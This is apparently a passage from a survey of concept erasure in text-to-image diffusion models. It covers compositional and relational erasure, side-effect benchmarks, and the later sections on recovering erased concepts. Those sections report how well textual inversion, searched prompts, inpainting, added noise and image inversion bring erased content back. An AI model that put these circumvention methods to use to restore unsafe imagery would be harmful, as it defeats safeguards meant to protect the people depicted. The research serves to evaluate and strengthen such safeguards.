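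Zhang, Liang and colleagues used each method's default settings and noted that most of the methods were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so better tuning might help. A solution matters more for newer models because they follow prompts more faithfully. Unedited FLUX.1 drew both concepts in 99.4% of pictures and avoided the unsafe combination in only 1.6%.

### Two later approaches

Mansi, Kori and colleagues criticize CoGFD for covering only the situations in its graph (*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, 2026). Their method, TRuST, finds the cross-attention weights that most affect how well a picture matches the target prompt, trains only those, and repeats the search after every step because the set keeps changing. TRuST needed 60 steps, while CoGFD needed 150.

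TRuST also erased four combinations from one model, including a drunk person driving a car and a child drinking alcohol. The CLIP score for these combinations fell from 31.3 to 21.1, while the score for other prompts fell only to 30.7. But Mansi and colleagues used everyday COCO captions as the other prompts, so the second score is little evidence of whether the model can still generate closely related scenes, such as an adult drinking wine.

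*Compositional Concepts Erasing* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses images instead of phrases to specify what to erase and what to keep. To erase cats in certain styles, the method averages the model's internal features for cats in the permitted styles. It then trains the features for those cats to point towards this average and the features for cats in the forbidden styles to point away from it.

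When Xiao and colleagues erased an object in six styles at once, a classifier missed the object in 87.1% of pictures in those styles and found it in 89.4% of pictures in the others. With UCE, the figures were 82.3% and 57.0%. Xiao and colleagues did not compare their method with CoGFD. Their method would also need changes to handle relations, because it averages features over the whole picture. This does little harm with styles, but it discards the positions that a relation such as a hug depends on.

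### Dog bites man

The definition that Nie and colleagues use is a conjunction, which lists who and what is in the picture but not who does what. Because "dog and bite and man" means the same as "man and bite and dog", the definition cannot distinguish a dog biting a man from a man biting a dog.

CoGFD is slightly better than its definition, because the first term of its loss uses the actual phrase. Training on "dog bites man" moves the output for that prompt away from the original picture and need not change the output for "man bites dog" as much. But the second term preserves only "dog", "bite" and "man", which are the parts of both phrases, so the edit can spread to the reversed phrase without being penalized.

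HarmfulCmb can't reveal this problem because its themes, such as a child drinking wine or driving a car, make sense in only one order. A test with the boy and the dog could reveal it, since either can hug the other.

Image models often confuse the roles in a relation even before an edit. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 models on sentences such as "a mouse chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a mouse". The test changes a sentence in two ways, once by reordering the words so that the meaning changes and once by rewording it so that the meaning stays the same. The score compares how much the picture's meaning changes in each case. An ideal model would score close to 1, but the best models scored about 0.2 overall, and the score for relations between objects was only 0.07. Those models are now old, and newer ones do respond to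 word order.

*Order Is Not Layout* (2026) has a scoring scheme that would suit such a test. It labels each picture as correct, as having swapped the roles or actions, or as too unclear to count. After an edit that targets "dog bites man", a tester could apply the same labels to pictures for "man bites dog" to see whether the model still shows the man biting the dog.

One possible remedy is to add the reversed phrase to the list that CoGFD preserves. The second term would then include D("man bites dog") alongside the three parts. For underage drinking, it could include "adult drinks wine" and "child drinks milk". Nie and colleagues did not try this, but a method that treats the relation as part of the target is based on a similar idea.

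### Triples instead of lists

An ordered triple distinguishes the subject of a relation from its object. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) represents "a dog chasing a ball" as ⟨dog, chase, ball⟩ and "a ball chasing a dog" as ⟨ball, chase, dog⟩. These triples are different, although they contain the same three concepts.

Anilkumar, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship-Aware Safety Unlearning for Multimodal LLMs*, aim to erase triples made of an object, a relation and another object, such as child–drinking–wine. They draw a graph in which objects are points and relations are the lines between them. One line is the target, and the others mark what the model should keep, including the same relation with different objects (an adult drinking wine) and the same objects in a different relation (a child standing next to a wine bottle).

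The training loss has six terms. One pushes the target's text and images apart, and another does the same for reworded versions of the target. Three preserve safe relations, single objects and unrelated concepts, and the last keeps the edited model close to the original. Anilkumar and colleagues train a LoRA with this loss, using images and captions generated by Google's Gemini models.

The test on CLIP used one harmless relation, a kid eating a hamburger. The table shows the cosine similarity between texts and images before and after the edit.

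| What the text and image show | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target, reworded | 0.301 | −0.387 |
| Target, in an unusual setting | 0.252 | −0.236 |
| Target, in an unusual image style | 0.272 | −0.430 |
| A single object from the target | 0.282 | 0.343 |
| A safe relation | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| A safe object | 0.287 | 0.298 |
| An unrelated relation | 0.322 | 0.275 |

The edit worked on rewordings such as "Youngster taking a bite of a meat patty", and the similarities that should have stayed the same changed by no more than 0.061. But the target's similarities became clearly negative, so the text and image vectors now point in partly opposite directions. Forgetting the relation would only require the text to match the image no better than an unrelated caption does.

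The examples of what the model kept are also easy ones, such as a happy child, a delicious hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower. A kid holding a hamburger, or an adult eating one, would show much better whether the edit had singled out the relation. The experiment also doesn't test roles, since only the kid can do the eating. The triples record who does what, but CLIP often fails to capture it, so the edited model might treat "a boy hugging a dog" and "a dog hugging a boy" alike even with the right triple in the graph.

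The main limitation is that CLIP doesn't generate images. Stable Diffusion 1 uses CLIP's text encoder, so a developer could try substituting the edited version. However, Anilkumar and colleagues trained on the similarity between one vector for the whole caption and one for the image, while Stable Diffusion uses a separate vector for each token. An edit that separates the caption from the image in CLIP might therefore barely change the generated picture, or might spoil it. Anilkumar and colleagues plan to apply the method to image generators next, and to check whether a model can still draw a child holding a wine glass after "child drinking wine" has been erased.

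## What happens to the rest of the picture?

If a developer erases cars from a model and someone then asks for "a blue car next to a dog", the model should draw the dog without the car. In practice the dog may turn blue, because "blue" is still in the prompt and now has only the dog to describe. Erasing a whole class causes a different problem, because the model can still draw members of the class. When the target is "mammal", models edited with some methods still draw "a poodle running in the park". Dai and colleagues give both examples. An edit can also damage neighbouring concepts, such as buses when the target is cars, much as erasing a person or character damages similar ones.

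### SEE: 79 objects in different sizes, colours and materials

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) measured all of this with a benchmark called SEE (Side Effect Evaluation). It covers 79 kinds of object from COCO, sorted into 11 classes such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each object has 64 prompts, which combine it with up to three attributes (size, colour and material), from "car" to "small red wooden car". There are 5,056 prompts in total, with four images for each.

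The table shows CLIP's classifications, in percent, for six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three vision-language models gave similar results. RECE extends UCE by also finding and erasing vectors that still produce the target. AdvUnlearn trains against prompts that bring the target back.

| Method | Erased concept left | Erased class left through its members | Other concepts kept | Attribute on the wrong object |
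|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92.7 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 84.3 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 83.5 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 81.3 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 83.3 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 84.3 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 83.5 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

The first column includes variants of the target, which the edited models often still draw. For example, they stopped drawing a bird when prompted with "a bird" but still drew one for "a red bird". Results also differ widely between objects, which the averages don't show. RECE left forks in 13% of images and teddy bears in 73%, partly because the unedited model drew a recognizable fork only 37% of the time.

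Erasing a class barely worked. After the methods erased "food", the models still drew "a large pizza", and seven of the 11 classes still appeared in more than 80% of images whichever method Saha and colleagues used. Some of these classes are odd targets, such as "outdoor", which consists of traffic lights, fire hydrants, stop signs, parking meters and benches. Few people would expect erasing that word to remove a parking meter. But "vehicle", "animal", "food" and "furniture" are ordinary classes, and they still appeared just as often.

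Erasing a concept also badly damaged neighbouring concepts. Erasing "cup" with UCE, RECE, MACE or SPM brought cups below 10%, but wine glasses also fell, from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasing "blue couch" left the models unable to draw a blue chair.

For the last column, each prompt named a target with an attribute and a second object without one. After the methods erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The unedited model already gave the attribute to the wrong object in 35% of images, so erasure made an existing weakness worse. Size moved to the other object more often than colour or material did, but it is the least convincing case because if a large couch disappears from beside a doughnut, the doughnut may look large only because it has more of the picture to fill.

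### Where the attention goes

In an unedited model, attention for the word "horse" concentrates on the horse, or spreads over the whole picture if the horse is missing. Saha and colleagues found the reverse after erasure. When an edit had removed the horse, attention for the word stayed concentrated in one region, and when the horse was still there, attention scattered, often into the background. Methods that failed to remove more of their targets also had more scattered attention.

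Possibly, a successful edit makes "horse" act like the anchor, so the word's attention concentrates on whatever replaces the horse. If a horse appears while the word "horse" attends to the background, the information probably comes from elsewhere, such as the other words in the prompt or self-attention. The puppy in Lu and colleagues' test survived in a similar way. A correlation across six methods can't confirm this explanation, but it does mean concentrated attention on an erased word isn't a sign of failure.

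Saha and colleagues also tried erasing the variants of a target, such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another. This removed couches more completely than erasing all 63 variants at once. But they measured only the effect on the target, and making that many edits in a row could do a lot of damage elsewhere, as repeated edits with UCE did in UnlearnCanvas.

### Looking up the poodle

HGSS, a method Dai and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is meant to fix both the poodle and the blue dog without changing the model's weights. It builds on Semantic Surgery, which searches the prompt for words whose CLIP vectors resemble the target's and subtracts their direction. The vector for "poodle" isn't close enough to the one for "mammal" for this to work reliably.

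HGSS therefore looks words up in WordNet, the lexical database, which arranges nouns from general to specific. A poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, so the software treats "poodle" as part of the target. It ignores links through very general entries such as "object", which would otherwise connect cars to apples. It also judges a compound as a whole, so that erasing mammals doesn't remove a baseball bat. For words that WordNet lacks, such as brand names, it falls back on CLIP similarity. It then replaces the prompt's vectors c with

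c − α Σ ω_k [E(t_k) − E(∅)]

where t_k are the words it found, ω_k are weights that add up to one, E is the text encoder, ∅ is the empty prompt and α sets the strength.

The second part of the method keeps attributes attached to their nouns. The software encodes the prompt again with blanks in place of the erased words, as a reference for what the remaining words should mean. Then it adjusts the prompt's vectors slightly at three points in the first half of generation. It does this early because the layout and colours are still forming. In "a blue car next to a brown dog", the adjustment makes the attention for "brown" match the attention for "dog" and differ from the attention for the rest of the prompt. Generation takes about 30% longer than with Semantic Surgery.

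Dai and colleagues tested each part separately on SEE:

| Version | Erased concept left | Erased class left through its members | Other concepts kept | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | 25.30 | 29.54 | 31.22 | 82.22 |
| With word hierarchy only | 9.88 | 12.19 | 21.39 | 42.44 |
| With early correction only | 24.71 | 29.40 | 31.31 | 72.01 |
| HGSS (both) | 8.08 | 10.02 | 30.04 | 38.30 |

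The word hierarchy accounted for nearly all of the fall from 29.54 to 10.02. It also did more than the correction to keep attributes off the wrong object, although Dai and colleagues designed the correction for that purpose. With both parts, the rate was 38.3%, close to the unedited model's 35.0%. The correction mainly restored other concepts that the word hierarchy had damaged.

When a prompt paired the target with another object, the target still appeared with its attribute in 41.4% of images, compared with 24.4% for RECE. Evasion was highest for indoor objects (25.5%) and kitchen objects (19.0%). Many of these have compound names, such as "teddy bear" and "wine glass", for which the baseball-bat rule makes the software conservative. Only 30% of other concepts survived. Dai and colleagues measured this with a different set of prompts from Saha and colleagues, so the figure can't show whether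 HGSS does more damage than UCE. All of these tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4.

HGSS can also look up related forms of a verb, so a developer who erased "hugging" could presumably catch "hug" and "hugs" too. SEE can't test this because it contains only objects. WordNet would be little help with prompts that describe a hug without naming it.

### Lookalikes, pairs and companions

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, which sorts more than 100 concepts by their relationship to the erased concept. After erasing cats, for instance, they checked whether the model could still generate tigers and cheetahs, and after erasing the sun, they checked the moon. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP still recognized the related concepts.

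| Relationship to the target | Example | Unedited model | Receler | MACE | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | Cat and tiger | 85.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 | 64.3 |
| Natural pair | Sun and moon | 88.5 | 57.5 | 70.7 | 64.6 |
| Same broader class | Goldfish and guppy | 92.1 | 36.7 | 66.9 | 60.1 |
| Similar painters | Van Gogh and Cézanne | 69.0 | 22.8 | 49.2 | 27.4 |

Pairs lost about as much as lookalikes, which suggests that appearing in the same contexts matters as well as looking similar (the sun and the moon do both). Similar painters lost the most relative to where they started, as in *EMMA*.

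UCE preserved lookalikes best, at 82.7%, but left the erased objects recognizable in 41.8% of images. Even pictures of the concepts it preserved got worse in ways that a classifier doesn't detect. After UCE erased cats, pictures of related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on a scale where higher scores mean fewer visual flaws, about the same as with MACE. Animals often had misplaced body parts. Eleven people compared pictures in pairs and generally preferred the unedited model's for quality and lack of distortion.

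An obvious remedy is to list neighbouring concepts to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased cats and protected similar animals such as tigers and panthers, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. They show this in pictures and give no rates. The result is expected from UCE's arithmetic, because protecting even one close neighbour slightly weakens the erasure. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms worked better, with a flaw score of 78.3 for lookalikes, compared with 71.9 for erasing the concept alone.

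An edit can also remove things that merely tend to appear with the target. *HOSE* notes that suppressing "tench", a freshwater fish, also suppresses watery backgrounds. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, chose one such companion for each of three targets, including stars for Van Gogh. Before the edit, CLIP recognized stars in 89% of the images that should have contained them. After Van Gogh was erased, it recognized them in only 5% with MACE, compared with 77% with ESD and 84% with UCE. MACE may have done so badly because it changes what surrounding words contribute. Zhang, Zhang and Liu found that erasing a style usually leaves the objects in the prompt intact, but stars may be an exception because of *The Starry Night*.

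Kim and colleagues' own method, ReCARE, finds companion words in images of the target and trains the model to preserve them. It kept stars in 90% of images and fresh water in 97%. The scores appear to depend on CLIP, although Kim and colleagues say they don't. They checked this by replacing CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, when scoring people, the companion they chose for nudity. AdvUnlearn's score rose from 0.36 to 0.80, while the unedited model's fell from 0.97 to 0.47.

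### How far does the damage spread?

In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a concept damages everything else or only what is close to it. They took 25 ImageNet concepts in five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment), erased one at a time, and generated 500 images of each concept to see what had changed.

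Most of the damage stayed within the erased concept's group. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, made the model worse at drawing other spaniels and setters but left trucks and churches almost unchanged. Erasing one concept could also harm a second more than erasing the second harmed the first. The oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells, got worse whatever the target was, even when it was Taylor Swift. The unedited model had drawn these two recognizably in only about 60% of images, compared with almost 100% for the other concepts. Weakly learned concepts therefore seem to be easier to damage, which may matter for relations that a model already draws poorly.

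The choice of anchor affected how much damage there was. A synonym did little harm but also erased little, and an unrelated anchor was no better than an empty one. Preservation was best with a close relative, such as another breed of spaniel. Bui and colleagues built this into a method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for the anchor that maximizes

‖ε_θ(c_T) − ε₀(c_A)‖² + λ‖ε_θ(c_A) − ε₀(c_A)‖²

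with z and t omitted. The first term rules out synonyms, because a synonym's prediction is too close to the target's. The second favours concepts that the edit is currently damaging, which tend to be the target's neighbours. The method then trains the model to make the same sum small, so that the target turns into the anchor and the anchor stays as it was.

After AGE erased five of ten kinds of object at once, a classifier's top five predictions still included the correct label for 95.6% of images of the other five. The figure was 97.6% for the unedited model, 79.9% for AP and 49.5% for UCE. AGE was less successful in a test by Kim and colleagues, where it left the tench recognizable in 63.8% of images.

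There may be a limit to how well any method can do. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, looked at the activations that prompts for a concept produce inside the model, and measured how much of the target's region overlaps with other concepts. They call the overlapping share κ. It was 0.89 for dogs and 0.27 for castles. Their theorem is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

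where γ is the average change in activations for other concepts, ε is the highest rate at which any prompt still produces the target, and L limits how quickly the content of the images can change with the activations. The idea is that some prompts for donkeys produce activations inside the horse region, so an edit that moves the whole region has to move those donkeys too. If there is any overlap, perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible. The proof assumes that the overlap, which is a share of the target's region, also covers a comparable share of the prompts for other concepts.

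On average, none of the 13 methods tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 erased the target more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the model's ability to draw the target's neighbours. TRuST came closest, erasing the target 94% of the time and keeping 76% of that ability. With STEREO, the neighbours of dogs moved 3.4 times as far as the neighbours of castles, close to the 3.3-fold difference in overlap. But in a further test with five targets whose overlaps ranged from 0.37 to 0.83, preservation fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%, so overlap only weakly predicts the damage.

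The same researchers found local damage on Flux too. After ESD erased dogs, cats or castles, the model kept only 36% to 41% of its ability to draw related objects, but at least 95% for unrelated ones. This is hard to reconcile with SEE, where the average for everything outside the target fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%. Some of SEE's targets are phrases such as "blue couch", which share a word with many harmless prompts. Shared words could spread the damage, but they wouldn't explain why erasing "large bed" also spoiled "red clock".

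### Counting, colours and positions

An edit could leave a model able to draw every object but less able to combine them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 methods and variants, then using prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark for such combinations. Higher scores are better. Positions are relations such as "to the left of". "Other relations" covers actions such as holding or looking at something, so it is the category closest to hugging.

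| Method | Nudity avoided | Colours | Positions | Counting | Other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0% | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.308 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.308 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.306 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.303 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.300 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.300 |
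| SalUn | 100% | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.276 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.197 |

Scores for positions fell most, by an average of 41% across all 17 methods. A few methods that nearly destroyed the model inflate that average, but the median fall was still 31%, compared with 15% for colours and 5% for counting. SPM, UCE and ACE kept their overall averages close to the unedited model's, so severe damage isn't inevitable. But an overall average can hide a large fall in one category. ACE's was unchanged even though its score for positions fell by 31%.

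Edited models may do worse on positions partly because they leave out objects. A model that omits the dog can't put it to the left of the banana. On GenEval, UCE's score for drawing two objects together fell by 24%, about as much as its position score in the table. GenEval's own position test is nearly useless for this model because the unedited version got only 3.3% of the images right (13 out of 400). ACE's apparent fall of 15% on that test amounts to two images.

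Relations such as "holding" appear to suffer much less, with an average fall of 7%. But the benchmark scores them with CLIP, and even EraseDiff, which could hardly draw anything, scored 0.197. If a useless picture scores roughly that much, the usable range is only about 0.11, and the average fall is 18% of that range. This is still less than the fall for positions, though CLIP may also have failed to detect errors in pictures that showed the right people and objects but the wrong relation.

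These edits targeted nudity, which has nothing to do with left and right. Edits for quite different targets can therefore change some of the weights a model uses to draw relations. This makes it harder to test whether a method has erased hugging, because some hugs might disappear after any edit of the same strength. A researcher could check by erasing something unrelated, such as castles, with the same method and counting how many hugs disappear. If erasing castles removes 20% of the hugs and erasing hugging removes 25%, most of the apparent success is general damage to the model.

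## Is an erased concept gone, or only cut off from its name?

If an edited model draws a town hall when asked for a church, the edit may have only redirected the word "church", leaving the model as able to draw churches as before. Or it may have made the model unlikely to draw churches whatever the prompt. In 2023, Pham, Marshall and colleagues concluded in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* that the erasure methods of the time worked much like input filtering.

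*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* turns these two possibilities into accounts that researchers can test. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the way the prompt guides the picture. In destruction-based removal, it lowers the target's unconditional likelihood, which is how often the model would draw it without any prompt. The difference is easiest to see by splitting the probability of an image x, given a prompt c, into two factors:

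P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the unconditional likelihood of an image x, and P(c | x) is how well the prompt c fits that image. Avoidance changes P(c | x), so different images fit the word "church", while removal lowers P(x) for every picture of a church.

Suppose the unedited model draws churches and town halls equally often without a prompt. An avoidance edit reverses the effect of the word "church", while a removal edit leaves that effect unchanged but makes churches a thousand times less likely. The table uses invented numbers to show the odds of getting a church instead of a town hall.

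| What the model is given | Unedited | After avoidance | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "church" | 100 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 1 to 10 |
| A description without the word | 50 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 1 to 20 |
| Most of a picture of a church | 100,000 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The avoidance edit blocks only the name. The removal edit also blocks the description, but it fails when the model is given an image showing most of a church, because a town hall fits the rest of the image so badly. Destruction-based removal can therefore fall short of strict removal, which leaves no way to produce the concept.

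A method's formula doesn't always show whether the method removes a concept or avoids it. ESD's formula suggests removal because it divides the likelihood of each image by P(c|x)^η, but its loss trains only the prediction for the target's prompt, which seems closer to avoidance.

The two accounts predict different behaviour. After avoidance, a search should find another input that produces churches, and the word "church" should produce varied pictures, since the edit pushes the model towards whatever it would draw without a prompt. After removal, most searches should fail, and the word should keep producing something close to a church. Removal should also damage similar concepts more than avoidance does, because they share features with the target.

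*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* compares pictures made at increasing erasure strengths. Gradient ascent and task vectors gradually degraded Van Gogh's style, while ESD abruptly replaced pictures in his style with a variety of others.

### Searching for another way in

The study tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were ten objects, such as a church, a parachute and a golf ball, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Two of the tests search for an input that brings the target back, one for a vector (textual inversion) and the other for words to put in the prompt.

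The table shows how often (in percent) a classifier recognized the target and how often it recognized unrelated concepts, which the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Target named | Learned vector | Searched words | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 70.4 |
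| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 52.2 |

When prompts name the target, all seven methods seem to erase it about equally well. A developer who tested only those prompts would probably choose UCE, which best preserves other concepts, and would not know that a learned vector brings the target back in 71.2% of images.

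These percentages describe objects. For the three painters, the study used CLIP similarity and averaged the scores with those for objects, so it doesn't show whether an erased style comes back more or less easily than an erased church.

The three methods that best withstood textual inversion also did the most damage to the model's ability to draw other things. After gradient ascent or STEREO, the model drew unrelated concepts recognizably only about half the time. This is what we would expect if these methods remove the concept itself, because making the model unlikely to draw churches means changing weights that it also uses for other things.

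Gradient ascent must have affected the targets far more than it affected everything else, so a general decline in drawing ability can't fully explain why the model resisted the search. Gradient ascent kept 52.2% of unrelated concepts and UCE kept 75.0%, so the first model was about 70% as capable as the second. If the models differed only in this way, textual inversion would have recovered about 50% of the targets after gradient ascent, but it recovered only 0.6%.

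Making an erased concept harder to recover does not always mean losing many more unrelated concepts. ESD-u kept unrelated concepts almost as well as ESD-x (70.4% against 71.3%), but textual inversion recovered fewer than half as many of the concepts ESD-u had erased. Textual inversion can search for a new text vector that gets around ESD-x's edits to the cross-attention layers, but this may help less against ESD-u, which changes other layers. The lower recovery rate is another reason to prefer ESD-u for objects.

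On these figures, task vectors resist textual inversion as well as STEREO does and cause less damage. They are weaker against words found by search, which recovered 10.3% of the targets after task vectors and only 3.7% after STEREO.

For prompts that name the target, pictures made after gradient ascent had an average CLIP score of 24.3 for similarity to the target, the highest of the seven methods, even though the classifier almost never recognized the target in them. Both results would be possible if the model drew something close to the target, such as another breed of dog instead of an English springer. A low recognition rate therefore doesn't rule out a close resemblance, which matters more for a person's likeness than for a dog.

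### Why a method can pass one test and fail another

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* also tests edited models without searching for an input. Some of these tests give the edited model visual context, such as a picture of the target with the middle missing or a picture that the unedited model has partly generated. Another adds extra random noise while the edited model generates an image from an ordinary prompt. The table again shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the target.

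| Method | Missing middle filled in | Half-made picture, early | Half-made picture, later | Extra noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 69.1 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| ESD-x | 69.1 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 |
| RECE | 68.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 68.5 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 63.8 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Task vectors | 66.8 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 61.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

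STEREO resisted words found by search better than any other method, but the rate at which the target reappeared rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when STEREO received a half-made picture from a later step. STEREO trains against text vectors that bring the target back, so it does well on tests that resemble this training. The training doesn't cover half-made pictures, and by the later handover more of the object is already there, so the edited model only has to finish a church that has been started.

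RECE has a similar weakness. A word search recovered only 7.2% of its targets, but a learned vector recovered 58.2%, and starting from a partly generated image recovered at least a third. A developer who ran only the word search would conclude that RECE was much safer than ESD-u, but either of the other two tests would rank ESD-u as safer.

The half-made pictures are useful for diagnosis, but someone trying to misuse the edited model is unlikely to use them. Making them requires the unedited model, which can already draw the church by itself.

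When the edited models filled in a missing part of an image, the classifier detected the target in 62% to 69% of the results for every method, close to the 77.7% for the unedited model. But the classifier may have been responding to the original parts of each picture, which made up most of it. A church is still recognizable with a part missing, for example, so these rates don't establish that the concepts survived erasure.

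CLIP scores are more informative here because the study calculated them only for the part of the image that the model had filled in. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. All the edits weakened the concept in the filled-in part, and by this measure STEREO weakened it most. ESD-u did better than gradient ascent, although gradient ascent had done better in the search for a vector.

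Adding extra noise is the simplest of these tests, because it uses the original prompt and needs no search or training. It can bring back the target in UCE and both versions of ESD, which suggests that these edits guide the model only weakly away from it. Even an ordinary, partly random way of generating images produced the target in 13% to 20% of images from these three models. A model that seems to have lost a concept when images are generated one way may therefore still draw it when they are generated another way.

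The figures for extra noise also benefit from repeated attempts. For each prompt, the researchers generated 24 versions and let CLIP choose the one closest to the target. If a model draws the target in 1% of single images, as ESD-u did when prompts named it, the chance of at least one success in 24 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

which is not far below the 27.7% in the table. The attempts were probably not independent, since the same calculation would predict 66% for UCE, where the actual figure was 21.9%. But a rate for the best of 24 pictures isn't comparable with a rate for single pictures, and part of the apparent effect of the noise may come from having more chances.

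The last test trains a small classifier to recognize the target, such as a church, in unfinished images, then uses it to steer the edited model. This steering revealed traces of the target even in models that had resisted other tests. However, the classifier has learned what the target looks like, so the test also brings in knowledge from outside the edited model.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes that most existing methods rely on avoidance. Nearly every test supports this for UCE and ESD-x. For the other methods, avoidance and removal are better seen as two ends of a scale. With task vectors and STEREO, the concept seems removed when the test searches for a vector that would bring it back, but both models could still fill in much of a missing target.

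### What would count as bringing back a hug?

These studies tested only objects and styles, leaving verbs, relationships and abstract ideas such as violence for other work. It is therefore unknown whether methods that resist the recovery of an erased object, such as a church, would also resist the recovery of an erased relation, such as a hug. Some of the tests would need to change to find out.

An edit that maps "hugging" to "standing next to" would be avoidance, since a description of the pose would probably still produce a hug. A removal edit would have to make the model unlikely to produce the pose, whatever the prompt. If the trade-off for objects also holds for relations, thoroughly erasing hugs would also damage the model's ability to depict other ways of holding things, such as carrying a dog.

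Handing a half-made picture to the edited model would be a poor test of whether the hug had been erased. The first, noisiest steps settle where bodies and limbs go, so the boy's arms might already be around the dog by then, and the edited model would only have to add details such as fur and fingers. A person's identity appears later, so the edited model would have to supply more of it after the same handover. A fair comparison between kinds of concept would require checking how much of each target was already visible when the edited model took over.

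Asking a model to fill in a missing part of an image has a similar problem. If someone blanks out the boy's arms but leaves his shoulders turned towards the dog, his pose still strongly hints at what is missing. The edited model's result would mean little without the unedited model's result for comparison, which would show how strong the hint is.

### Vectors and images as inputs

People often give image models inputs other than text. Personalization tools learn a vector for someone's own dog or garden, and editing tools start from an uploaded picture. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasure still works with such inputs. They erased ten everyday objects and animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4 using ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against altered prompts. They then counted how often an object detector found the target.

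For uploaded pictures, they used inversion, which works backwards from a finished picture to the starting noise that would produce it. The model then generates a picture from that noise. The results below for inverted pictures come from runs without a text prompt, where recovery was highest.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the target | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Searched prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
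| Vector learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Vector learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Image inverted with the unedited model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Image inverted with the edited model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

With a vector learned on the edited model, models edited by ESD and UCE produced the target almost as often as the unedited model did for ordinary prompts (96.1%). A vector learned on the unedited model was much less effective. UCE's arithmetic suggests that this is because the unedited model's vector for a dog may lie close to the word "dog", where the edit has a strong effect. A vector learned on the edited model has to work despite the edit, so the search favours vectors that the edit barely affects.

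Another result fits this explanation. When Weng and colleagues slightly altered the example images, so that the vectors learned on the unedited model drifted in meaning, recovery rose to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE but hardly changed for Receler.

A company can prevent users from learning a vector on the edited model by withholding its weights. But if the company accepts vectors from users, users can still learn them on the public original model.

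Receler resisted attacks that altered the text, which its training had prepared it for. Searched prompts produced the target no more often than ordinary ones, and vectors learned on the unedited model produced it slightly less often. But its training had not prepared it for altered starting noise, so with inverted images it produced the target about as often as the other two methods did.

UCE reached 95.2% for images inverted with the unedited model because it edits only how the model uses text and leaves an empty prompt almost unaffected. Without a prompt, the edited model is therefore nearly the original. Naming the target in the prompt gave the edits more text to act on. Even then, all three methods produced the target in more than half of the images inverted with the edited model.

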